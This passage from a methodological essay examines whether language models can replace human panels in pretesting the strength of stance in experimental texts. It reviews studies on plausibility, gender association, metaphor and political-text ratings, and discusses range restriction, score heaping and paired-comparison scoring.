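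Hinckley's treatment of judges he considered careless caused more trouble. Like Thurstone and Chave, he discarded anyone who put 30 or more statements into one pile. He noticed bunching at the extremes among some white students and wrote that it was "especially noticeable" among the Black students. He assumed this was because the judges were careless and poor at telling the statements apart.

In 1952, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif challenged the conclusion and the assumption. They found that strongly committed judges displaced statements, and that Hinckley's rule could remove these judges from the data because their sincere judgments could look like careless sorting. Someone with a great deal at stake may see insults of different severity as equally hostile.

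This could easily happen. Suppose 114 statements are spread evenly over eleven piles, and a judge agrees with everyone else about seven of the piles but sees no difference among the four most hostile. She puts about 41 statements into a single pile, so the rule excludes her, and the results don't show that she took part. If the team kept her ratings, they would correlate with the ordinary placements at 0.97, which would hide the fact that her ratings lack three of the scale's ten steps.

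People can thus put items in the same order but group them differently, which helps explain how Hinckley's high correlations and the displacement found by Hovland and Sherif can both be right. In a later essay, *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif wrote that even when people agree on the order, their groupings can vary with their attitudes. He argued that holding a position on a controversial issue means sorting other positions by their distance from one's own. As an example, he cited a 1958 study in which Carolyn Sherif let people sort 100 cards into however many categories they chose.

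Refusals may have narrowed Hinckley's sample further. At one of the Black colleges, students resented the study so much that about half of one class refused to sort the statements. Hinckley found that the rest sorted them much as students elsewhere did, and took this as evidence that emotion doesn't affect judgment. But the students who felt most strongly may have been the ones who refused.

Hinckley was more cautious about differences in what people are used to. Two judges with the same attitude might disagree about how extreme eating at the same table is. One might see it as the height of social recognition, while another, who lives where it is customary, might see it as much less extreme. Hinckley thought that such judges could produce quite different scales. Readers of the minimum-wage answers may differ in the same way. Someone in a city with a high minimum wage may see a proposed increase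 as modest, while someone in a low-wage town may see the same figure as drastic.

This history is a reason to sample the readers who matter and to be careful about excluding any of them. The minimum-wage team can look for careless raters by showing one answer twice and checking whether the two ratings agree, which doesn't penalize anyone for using the ends of the scale. A team that replaces its panel with a model no longer chooses which readers to exclude, because the model's single score per answer leaves out any group whose judgments it fails to predict.

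### Similar scores on different grounds

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, argue that a model can match human ratings without judging as people do. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked each model whether an outlet was reliable, where it stood politically, and which keywords explained its answers. They compared the models' answers with those of NewsGuard, whose experts rate news sites by fixed criteria.

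The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets; GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of them. All six models agreed strongly with NewsGuard on political orientation.

Loru and colleagues also tested the models with only the outlets' web addresses, without the homepages. They measured agreement with the experts using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their agreement with the experts from the outlet's name alone, so a model that seems to evaluate a page may largely be reproducing the outlet's reputation.

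In a smaller experiment, fifty Italian speakers with no training in checking sources each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and judged six Italian news sites after browsing each site's homepage and up to two articles. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the comparison covers the 27 sites that the agents could open. The agents flagged every site that NewsGuard called unreliable, while the participants' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the participants considered reliable.

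People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace judgment with statistical approximation, and call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

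The conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model's ranking of criteria or list of keywords is just more output, and may not reveal how the model reached its verdict. The experiment also didn't establish Loru and colleagues' assumption that the people reasoned about content. Fifty people each judged six of the 37 sites, which gives about eight judgments per site, and the agents all ran on one model. The test with web addresses is better evidence because it changed what the models received and measured the effect on their scores.

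Even so, the lay experiment is a warning for pretests, because the agents agreed much more closely with the experts than with ordinary readers. That is useful for fact-checking but a defect when a team wants to measure perception. It also makes studies in which models agreed with experts, such as Benoit and colleagues' work on party manifestos, less reassuring for such a team.

The basis for a model's scores matters in a pretest because experiments often separate features that usually occur together. In ordinary writing about the minimum wage, people who demand a large raise also tend to use forceful language. Suppose readers judge an answer's strength mostly by its language, while a model's scores depend mostly on the dollar figure. If the two features correlate at 0.9 in the team's pool of 84 answers, the model's scores will correlate highly with the readers'. But a team that wants to study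 stance apart from tone would write a calm demand for $30 and a furious plea for an extra 50 cents. On answers like these, the model's scores would differ from the readers', and the team couldn't have predicted this from the earlier correlation.

### A panel is also an estimate

Supporters of model ratings have a good reply. The experiment depends on how its participants will perceive the texts, and a team that uses a pretest panel is also predicting this, from the perceptions of other people. If both methods predict, the team should choose the one with the smaller error.

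A panel's error combines noise from using a limited number of people with bias from recruiting people who differ from the intended readership. If single ratings have a variance of σ² around the panel population's mean, and that mean differs from the readership's by *b*, then a panel of *n* people has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*.

With a variance of 2, as in the earlier example, ten unbiased raters have an expected squared error of 0.2, or a typical error of 0.45 of a step. A model with a typical error of 0.40 would be more accurate, and the panel would need 13 raters to outperform it. If the panel had a bias of 0.3 of a step, it would need 29 raters, and with a bias of 0.4 no number would be enough.

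Some evidence suggests that models can predict this well, at least for partisanship. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared partisanship scores from five models with people's average scores for 250 television news segments. Three commercial models accounted for 82% to 84% of the variance in the human scores, which implies correlations of at least 0.90. Two openly downloadable models accounted for about 75%. The materials probably explain part of the difference between these results and Hall's finding that models predict perceptions poorly. News segments can fall anywhere between the parties, while most of the AI answers in his study leaned the same way, which tends to lower correlations.

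Cheap panels can be unrepresentative. Suppose the experiment's participants will be half Democrats and half Republicans, but three quarters of the panel are Democrats. If Republicans see a particular answer as 0.6 of a step more extreme than Democrats do, the panel's mean will be 0.15 too low, however many people the team recruits in those proportions. The team can correct this error by asking raters for their party and weighting their answers accordingly. It can't do so with a single model rating, and prompting a model to answer as a Republican only produces another prediction.

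A team can use the spread of ten people's ratings to estimate how far their average may be from that of everyone who could have been on the panel. This estimate assumes that the team drew the raters fairly, but not that the new answers resemble old ones. Repeating a question to a model shows how consistent the model is, but not how accurate, since it can be consistently wrong. The only way to find a model's typical error, such as the 0.40 in the comparison above, is to have people rate answers of the same kind.

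## The case for screening with models and checking with people

Even if only people can show how far off a model's ratings are, a team can still use a model to discard clearly unsuitable drafts before a panel rates the rest. Sarstedt (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, recommends something similar for consumer research. Silicon samples are model-generated answers that stand in for those of human respondents. How closely they match people's answers varies a lot by domain, and Sarstedt considers them particularly promising for early work such as pretests and pilot studies. In survey research, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Simulated respondents could rank survey questions that didn't exist when the model was trained, but means, variances and the size of group differences still had to come from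 people.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the minimum-wage team starts with 800 drafts. If the model discards a good one, the team can generate another at almost no cost. But a bad draft that the model keeps will weaken the experiment if nobody notices it. For example, if readers see one of the two "+1" answers in the graded set as a +2, the "+1" step averages +1.5, which is 1.5 below the "+3" step instead of 2. If distrust grows in proportion to perceived strength, the difference in trust between those steps shrinks by a quarter, and the team needs nearly 80% more participants to detect it.

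Precision is the share of kept texts that are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable texts that the screen keeps. Suppose 200 of the 800 drafts are suitable. A strict screen keeps 100 drafts, 95 of them suitable, so its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.475. A lenient screen keeps 200 drafts, 160 of them suitable, so its precision and recall are both 0.80. The lenient screen has the higher F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, at 0.80 against 0.63. The team should still prefer the strict screen because it supplies more than the 84 answers the team wants to show the panel and lets through only 5 unsuitable drafts instead of 40.

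Checking with a panel limits the harm from unsuitable drafts that get past the model. Having 15 people rate such a draft wastes £1.35 at the 9 pence per rating that Le Mens and Gallego paid, and the draft spoils the experiment only if the panel also misses the problem.

However, discarding good drafts does little harm only if they resemble the good drafts that are kept. A model that mistakes a calm tone for a moderate stance will reject every calm demand for a $30 minimum wage that the team wrote for its "+3" step. Writing more of them won't help, because the model will reject those too, and the panel's ratings of the remaining drafts won't show that any are missing. The team should therefore have the panel rate a random sample of the discarded drafts. Teams that study existing texts, such as tweets from Congress, need to be even more careful because they can't write replacements.

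### Plausible and implausible sentences

Most tests of models as pretest raters come from linguistics, where researchers pretest something other than stance. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) studied ratings of how plausible the event in a sentence seems. Experimenters might compare reading times for "The photographer that the manager sent was helpful" and "The contract that the manager sent was helpful" to learn whether two nouns for living things interfere with each other. But if sending a contract seems more plausible than sending a photographer, that could explain a difference in reading times instead. So the experimenters first ask people to rate plausibility, usually on a numerical scale.

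Amouyal and colleagues took four sets of sentences that people had rated from 1 to 7. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, up to three examples for each point on the scale and collected 20 ratings per sentence.

| Sentences | Example | Human ratings per sentence | Correlation, GPT-4 and people | Correlation, two halves of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs with embedded questions | "The park ranger documented which eagle the hunter had shot" | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
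| 491 sentences of varied structure | "The suspect changed the file" | about 20 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 48 sets of four passive sentences | "The shirt had been recently sharpened" | 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 50 simple, plausible sentences | "The nurse fetched the intern" | 40 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Amouyal and colleagues use the last column as a rough upper bound, which the Spearman-Brown correction raises to between 0.93 and 0.97. GPT-4 falls furthest below this bound on the simple sentences, which contain no nonsense to detect.

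Amouyal and colleagues then simulated how experimenters use the ratings to filter sentences. An experimenter might, for example, remove implausible sentences by dropping any with a mean below 5. They converted GPT-4's ratings to the human scale, using a line fitted on the other three sets, and tried a range of cutoffs. Filtering by GPT-4's ratings kept most of the good sentences with very high precision on the embedded questions and the varied sentences. On the passives, it could keep only about half of the good ones at a precision of 0.8 to 0.9. Filtering worked well overall for the opposite task, removing plausible sentences from a set that should be implausible.

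The fine-grained task was matching pairs of equally plausible sentences, which experimenters often need. They usually accept a pair if a t-test finds no significant difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. Amouyal and colleagues used 40 pairs of the simple sentences to look for a cutoff on the difference between a model's two ratings that would accept the same pairs, but they found no useful one. Precision soon fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, so people's ratings had ruled out more than half of the pairs that the cutoff accepted. The best F1 was 0.55.

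They conclude that even GPT-4 isn't good enough for fine distinctions. But their matching test used the older GPT-3.5, because it had the highest correlation with people on these sentences (0.79). GPT-4 was just behind, so it probably wouldn't have done much better, but the result is weak evidence about models released since.

The more lasting finding is that model and human ratings correlated at 0.79, but the differences within pairs correlated at only 0.31. This can easily happen because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in plausibility comes from what the sentences share, and that a model gets this part exactly right. The other quarter comes from the individual sentence, and on this part the model's ratings correlate with people's at only 0.3. The overall correlation is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.83. Subtracting one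 sentence's rating from the other's cancels the shared part and leaves a correlation of 0.3. Two answers in favor of a higher minimum wage also have a lot in common, including the side they take, and a team choosing between them for the "+1" step needs a model that can judge how they differ.

### Direction without strength

Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025), in *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, asked whether German noun phrases bring a man or a woman to mind, and how strongly. A stance pretest also measures both direction and strength. *Die Flugbegleitung* (flight attendant), for example, typically suggests a woman. Each of 132 people labeled 29 of 116 phrases as male, female or neither and rated the strength of any male or female association from 1 to 5, which gave 33 responses per phrase. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same questions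 33 times per phrase.

By majority vote, people labeled 39 phrases male, 11 female and 65 neither, with one tie. GPT-4o labeled 31 male, 16 female and 69 neither, and the larger Llama's totals were even closer to the human ones. The smaller Llama labeled 111 phrases male and never chose "neither", so even a coarse screen can fail if the model is poorly chosen.

Strength was harder for all three models to rate. Their average ratings were close to people's, at about 4, but people used the whole scale and the models rarely gave a low value. The standard deviation was 1.17 for people and 0.5 for GPT-4o. A team using such a model to look for weak associations would find hardly any, and a team pretesting stance could have the same trouble finding mild answers.

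The models also failed to reproduce people's disagreements. All 33 people agreed on only two phrases, *Gangster* and *Lebewesen* (living being), while each model gave most phrases the same label all 33 times. Lang and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which partly explains this uniformity. But Amouyal and colleagues set it to 1.5 and still found that models' ratings varied far less than people's. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), twenty simulated GPT-4o "participants" rated words and pictures at a temperature of 1. They were instructed to use the full scale, but their ratings were also more uniform than people's.

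Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a model's answer may resemble an average over the many people whose writing it learned from, and averages vary less than individuals do. If they are right, asking a model repeatedly won't show which texts divide readers. A team that wants to drop ambiguous texts, as Thurstone and Chave did, still needs people to judge them.

Lang and colleagues think models may be useful for selecting items, but they warn against using model ratings in calculations that depend on how spread out the ratings are, such as how many participants to recruit. The number needed rises with the square of the standard deviation, so a team that assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true value was 1.17 would recruit less than a fifth of the people it needed.

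Their own study followed the middle view in a small way. They used the models' labels to divide the phrases into four lists, so that no participant would see mostly male or mostly female ones, but they collected the ratings from people. A few wrong labels would have done little harm, because they would only have left the lists slightly unbalanced.

### Metaphors and the pull of easy cases

Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues are more optimistic in *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025). They collected earlier human ratings of 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o nearly the same instructions the human raters had received. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.79 for comprehensibility in English. The correlation for familiarity was 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian. The correlation for how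 easily a metaphor evokes a mental picture was 0.65 in Italian but only 0.37 in English.

The models did much better on some of the comparison sentences. In English, their comprehensibility ratings of literal and nonsensical statements correlated with people's at more than 0.96, and in Italian their familiarity ratings of such statements correlated at 0.82 to 0.92. For English familiarity, the comparison sentences were all literal, and the correlations were only 0.53 to 0.63. The most likely reason is that when a set contains both sense and nonsense, a model can get a high correlation just by telling them apart. A pool of fierce attacks on the minimum wage and equally fierce defenses of it would inflate a model's correlation in the same way.

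The models' errors were larger for metaphors that people rated highly, especially on familiarity and imagery. People treated conventional metaphors as ordinary expressions, while the models gave them lower scores. GPT-4o also did worse on metaphors based on physical resemblance ("Some singers are nightingales", 0.60) than on those about psychological traits ("Parents are shields", 0.77). Overall correlations would not have shown either weakness.

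Mangiaterra and colleagues went further than most by testing whether models' ratings could replace human ratings in an analysis. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted how quickly people decided that a metaphor made sense almost as well as human ratings did. But no model's imagery ratings predicted a brain response that human imagery ratings did predict. They conclude that GPT models, particularly the larger ones, can replace or supplement human raters of metaphors. Replacement is too strong a conclusion for familiarity and imagery, because they don't report how well two groups of people would agree, and a correlation of 0.61 could be close to that level or far below it.

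### Studies closer to stance

No published study seems to have pretested stance strength with both a model and a human panel and then chosen stimuli from the results. Symeonaki, Stamou and colleagues came closest in *Examining the development of attitude scales using Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They revived Thurstone's method for statements about people with AIDS and compared a model's sorting with that of 75 human judges. Even perfect agreement on the order of those statements wouldn't show that a model can pretest the minimum-wage team's texts, since statements in a Thurstone pool range widely, from open hostility to warm support.

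Models can match people's labels exactly when researchers test only the extremes. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), two of the researchers labeled 100 arguments that a model had written to either strongly agree or strongly disagree with a statement, and GPT-4.1's labels matched both researchers' on all 100. Adding a neutral category makes the task harder for people too. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model came at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student did. That count includes ties, which are common with only three labels.

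These labels don't measure how strong a stance is. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out that a prompt whose stance every annotator recognizes may be milder than one whose stance half of them miss. So when annotators agree on which side an answer takes, a team can't conclude that its stance is strong.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* asked its three volunteers how strongly each answer leaned, but it did so to check its measurements, not to choose stimuli. It claims only that the models captured the general direction of people's judgments, and it allows that models and people may disagree substantially about individual answers.

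*Lost Before Translation* (2026) pretested the strength of posts using only a model's ratings. The posts came in five levels of intensity, and the model rated each post 20 times. When it rated posts one at a time, its average ratings rose from 1.80 at the lowest level to 5.95 at the highest. The third and fourth levels were only half a point apart, at 3.60 and 4.10, and the ratings of each had a standard deviation of more than 1. When the model was given several posts together, that gap grew to 1.11 and the ratings barely varied. It may have been ranking the posts against each other, which would make its ratings more consistent whether or not human readers would notice the same differences.

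*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, reports the most discouraging result for screening with models and checking with people. In the study, a model decided which generated claims to accept for a collection, and two people then rated the trustworthiness of 180 claims without knowing the model's decisions. Their mean rating was 3.24 for accepted claims and 2.95 for rejected ones. A randomly chosen accepted claim has a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two raters also disagreed with each other, so even an excellent filter would have looked mediocre. Still, the study presents the result as a limit on the model judge. Trustworthiness is a subtler quality than which side a text is on, but a team can't assume that a screen works just because its task sounds coarse.

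### Checking the model against people

In their guide to norming single words, Conde and colleagues recommend collecting human ratings of the kind of item the team wants to measure, then comparing the model's correlation with people to the correlation between groups of people. If the two correlations are indistinguishable, a model's judgment may be able to replace one person's. Conde and colleagues advise against relying on model ratings of any item that people haven't also rated.

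Their own tutorial ends by estimating ratings for words without human data. This seems to break this rule, but it is understandable because a dictionary has too many words for people to rate. The minimum-wage team's graded set has only 14 answers, so the team has no good reason to leave any of them to a model.

Human ratings of other materials are a poor substitute for ratings of the texts being tested. When Amouyal and colleagues trained GPT-4 further on three of their sentence sets, its correlation with human ratings on the remaining set fell from 0.92 to 0.62 when that set was the embedded questions, and from 0.78 to 0.53 when it was the simple sentences. Success with one model doesn't necessarily carry over to its successor either. Conde and colleagues got worse word ratings from GPT-4.5 than from the older GPT-4o, and they advise repeating the check every time, even when rerunning a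 program that worked before.

They also recommend a separate query for each item, since earlier items can influence later ratings. A team can test for this influence by submitting the same list in two different orders. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings suggests a problem. The advice to use separate queries conflicts with the steadier ratings in *Lost Before Translation*, where the model saw posts together. The minimum-wage team could try both methods and keep whichever matches its panel better.

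*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* recommends registering a model's predictions after the questions are final but before anyone has answered them. That way, the model can't have memorized the answers, and the researchers can't adjust the prompt until the predictions fit them. The minimum-wage team could do the same by saving the model's ratings before the panel starts.

The human panel also needs checking. To find careless raters, Conde and colleagues correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and look for people whose ratings show no relationship to that average. This is less strict than Hinckley's rule because it keeps committed judges whose placements still follow the usual order. They also warn that some participants may now let an AI system answer for them. If a participant's ratings match a popular chatbot's more closely than other people's,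 the participant has probably used one, and a team that keeps those ratings will be checking one model against another.

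## Can models separate mild from strong texts on the same side?

A graded set needs texts that differ in strength, but a model's ratings can correlate highly with a panel's just because the model recognizes which side each text takes. Mistaking a +1 answer for a +2 hardly changes the correlation over all 84 answers, but it puts that answer at the wrong step in the set.

### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

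Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and a short derivation shows how large it can be. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's and the panel's ratings over all the answers. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the panel's ratings on one side of the issue, divided by their standard deviation overall. If both sets of ratings are in units of their overall standard deviations, the model's rating equals *r* times the panel's plus an error with a variance of 1 − *r*². Among answers on one side, the panel's ratings have a standard deviation of only *u*, so the part of the model's ratings that follows the panel has a variance of *r*²*u*². The error stays the same size. Dividing the covariance, *ru*², by the two standard deviations gives:

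same-side *r* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Assuming *u* is 0.4, an *r* of 0.92 gives a same-side correlation of 0.68. The assumed *u* is close to the minimum-wage team's value of 0.41, which is the standard deviation of their answers at +1, +2 and +3 (0.82) divided by the standard deviation of all their answers (2).

| Overall correlation | Same-side correlation if *u* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.47 |
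| 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.98 | 0.89 |

The formula assumes that the model's errors are equally large all along the scale, and that one step on the panel's scale always moves the model's rating by the same amount. The crude model from earlier, which only gives ratings of −2, 0 or +2, violates the second assumption. Its overall correlation is 0.93, for which the formula gives about 0.71 on each side, but it gives a +1 text and a +3 text the same rating. A team therefore has to calculate the same-side correlation from its own ratings and can use the formula as a benchmark. A result far below the benchmark means that the model separates the two sides better than it separates mild from strong texts. The narrower range within each party probably explains only part of why GPT-4o's within-party correlations were lower in Le Mens and Gallego's test.

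*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of how range affects agreement. The researchers had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six standard test collections, none of which concerned stance strength. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, also falls when one set of scores is consistently higher or more spread out than the other.

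When models and students rated how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5, their average scores agreed at 0.905. For the quality of chatbots' open-ended answers, agreement was only 0.517, even though the typical difference between the averages was smaller, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2%. This is most likely because the chatbot answers were close together in quality, so even small errors changed their order. The same problem could arise with texts on the same side of an issue, which are also close together.

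Range isn't the only problem. For summaries of news articles, the average of the six models had a reliability of 0.573, compared with 0.930 for the average of the 12 students. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six students would still have a reliability of about 0.87. People could see differences among these summaries that the models didn't score consistently. The models' reliability over all 150 items was 0.944, which hid this weakness.

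### Scores that pile up

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared several ways of getting finer scores from models. They used three collections of political texts that trained online workers had compared two at a time:

- 334 survey answers about immigration, which workers compared for how much fear, anxiety or worry they expressed (6,489 pairs).
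- 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, which workers compared for how negative they were about the candidates (9,489 pairs).
- 3,499 statements by members of Congress at committee hearings, which workers compared for grandstanding, as opposed to stating facts or seeking information (38,348 pairs).

All three of these require people to judge how much of a quality a text has, though none is a rating of stance strength. The advertisements range from praise to attack, so they have two sides, like a pool of answers for and against a policy. Fear of immigration ranges from none to extreme, which is more like grading texts on the same side.

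When Licht and colleagues asked models to rate these texts from 1 to 9, the ratings clustered on a few values, a pattern called heaping. It was especially clear in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Models asked for a score from 0 to 100 often give multiples of 5 and 10, which may be partly because some numbers are more common in the training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

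Scores from different models also clustered at different values. Raw scores from two models often agreed only moderately at best, even when the same company made both. The human scores for fear of immigration had two symmetrical peaks around the middle of the scale, and no model reproduced that shape.

A model can heap its scores on a few values and still have a high rank correlation. If texts are evenly spread along a scale, a model that correctly divides them into an upper and a lower half, and makes no other distinction, has a rank correlation of 0.87 with their true order. Llama 3.3 70B's rank correlation for the advertisements was hardly any higher, at 0.89, so it may have done little more than tell attack ads from promotional ones.

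The minimum-wage team's plan would fail if the model gave +2 to nearly every answer in favor of a raise, because the team would have no candidates for the +1 and +3 steps. The team could use human ratings to find those answers' average position, but it couldn't recover the differences among them.

### Four ways to get a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number and take its most likely reply. Licht and colleagues tested this direct score against paired comparisons, scores weighted by the model's probabilities, and models they trained on human comparisons.

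With paired comparisons, the model never names a number, so it can't heap its answers on a favorite one. It only picks which of two texts shows more of the quality. A statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry then converts these choices into scores. Each text *i* gets a score *zᵢ*, and the probability that it beats text *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*zᵢ*) + exp(*zⱼ*))

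A text that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. The procedure searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts, and the team's 84 answers make 3,486 pairs. Thurstone and Chave decided against this method a century ago because it required so many comparisons. A sample of pairs is usually enough, however. In Licht and colleagues' collections, each text appeared in only 20 to 38 pairs on average.

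Models can also favor a text because of its position or label, so Licht and colleagues presented each pair in four arrangements and averaged the results. In one example, the model's probability of choosing the same text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 in the four arrangements, so using only the second would have reversed the preference.

Another drawback of paired comparisons is that they can show that one answer favors a raise more strongly than another, but not which answer is neutral. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To find the zero point, the team would need to include an answer that people have already judged to be neutral.

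Probability weighting starts from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. Instead of taking the most likely rating, the researcher averages all the ratings on the scale, weighted by their probabilities:

*s* = (1/*p*) × Σ *k* · P(*k*)

Here P(*k*) is the probability that the model replies with the rating *k*, and *p* is the total probability of all the ratings on the scale. Dividing by *p* corrects for the chance that the model replies with something else. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, a model might give one answer a 95% chance of a 5 and a 5% chance of a 6, and another answer a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 6. Their direct scores are both 5, but their weighted scores are 5.05 and 5.45.

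The method works best when each rating is a single token. Licht and colleagues stopped their scale at 9 because some models produce 10 as two tokens. A minus sign could cause the same problem, so the minimum-wage team should ask for ratings from 1 to 7 and convert them afterward. The method also needs the token probabilities, which companies often restrict. OpenAI's service for GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of the texts, at least one rating on the scale was missing from those 20. A team without the probabilities could approximate the weighted score by asking the question many times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the replies.

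Weighting ratings by their probability helps only if the model spreads that probability over several ratings. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on its top rating that averaging barely changed the scores, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B spread it more widely and produced smoother scores. Letting a model reason before answering can also concentrate nearly all the probability on one rating, so Licht and colleagues asked for the number alone.

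The remaining method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Licht and colleagues trained models on pairs of texts to give a higher score to the text people had chosen in each pair. The trained model can then score texts one at a time, without comparisons. One of these models, DeBERTa-v3-large, is roughly a hundredth the size of the largest models they prompted with instructions alone.

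### Which method ranks best?

The table shows results for DeBERTa after training and for Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model that matched or beat the other prompted models' best rank correlations. Qwen received five examples with human judgments for each prompt. The figures in brackets are RMSEs, and each set of scores runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negativity of ads | Grandstanding |
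|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, paired comparisons | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Qwen, probability-weighted scores | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |
| DeBERTa, trained on all available pairs | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.16) |

Unweighted direct scores generally did worse. People usually judge more reliably when they compare two texts than when they rate one, but the models didn't gain the same advantage. Qwen ranked all three collections better with weighted scores than with paired comparisons, and the weighted scores took much less computation.

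Paired comparisons gave smaller numerical errors for grandstanding and fear of immigration, which could matter to a team that needs evenly spaced steps. But the human scores also came from paired comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model and human scores may have similar distributions simply because they share a method. Paired comparisons might not have the same advantage when checked against a pretest panel that rates one answer at a time.

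Fine-tuning was the best way to rank grandstanding. With 500 human comparisons, DeBERTa already had a rank correlation of 0.67, about the same as Qwen's 0.66. But 2,000 comparisons are more than the 1,260 ratings the minimum-wage team would collect if 15 people rated all 84 answers. Training a model makes more sense for a team with thousands of drafts or many planned experiments on the same issue.

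Giving the smallest Qwen model five worked examples raised its rank correlation for fear of immigration from 0.63 to 0.81. Choosing examples from particular points on the scale didn't consistently work better than choosing them at random.

Qwen's ratings matched the workers' scores more closely than those of human experts did. Qwen's rank correlation with the workers' scores was 0.85 for fear of immigration and 0.91 for the advertisements, compared with 0.77 and 0.85 for experts who rated the texts directly. Licht and colleagues also examined 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the workers had ranked in strongly opposite orders. Four people judged these pairs without knowing which order came from the model. They agreed with Qwen on about two thirds of the pairs and with the workers on only one pair, and most of the rest were ties.

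This suggests that some of the model's apparent errors came from noise in the human scores. It doesn't show that Qwen is generally more accurate than the workers, because pairs with extreme disagreements are especially likely to include human scores that are wrong by chance. Also, two of the four judges were among the paper's authors, and the four agreed with one another only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41).

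The workers and models also followed written rules. For the advertisements, one rule was that attacking a candidate's character is generally more negative than attacking the candidate's record. Shared rules make it easier for a model to match people, but readers in a stance pretest are given no such rules.

### The same order, different distances

Two models can rank texts almost equally well but differ greatly in how accurately they score them. Without worked examples, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B had rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 for the advertisements, but their RMSEs were 0.134 and 0.288. On the minimum-wage team's seven-point scale, which is six steps from end to end, these would be errors of 0.8 and 1.7 steps.

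Llama's error was larger because its scores heaped around 0, 0.9 and 1, even with five examples and probability weighting. GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and an RMSE of 0.253, was closer to Llama than to Qwen, so the problem isn't limited to models that anyone can download. All of these models date from 2024. Newer models' scores may heap less, but a high rank correlation wouldn't be evidence of that.

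A researcher who only needs to know which of two ads is more negative could use any of these models about equally well. But the minimum-wage team needs its +1, +2 and +3 answers to be roughly equally far apart, so it should check each model's score distribution and RMSE before choosing one.

Changing the rating scale could also reduce heaping, but there is little evidence for any particular scale. Across six tasks, Li and colleagues found that agreement between models and students was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on a 0–100 scale, and 0.805 on a 0–10 scale, and they recommend the 0–5 scale. But agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the test doesn't show what happens when they can choose only from six whole numbers.

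Each model's scores weren't always consistent across scales. For the chatbot answers, the intraclass correlation between the same model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.74 and was as low as 0.48 for one model. The team should therefore choose one scale before collecting any ratings and use it for both the model and the panel.

### Checks on AI-written political answers

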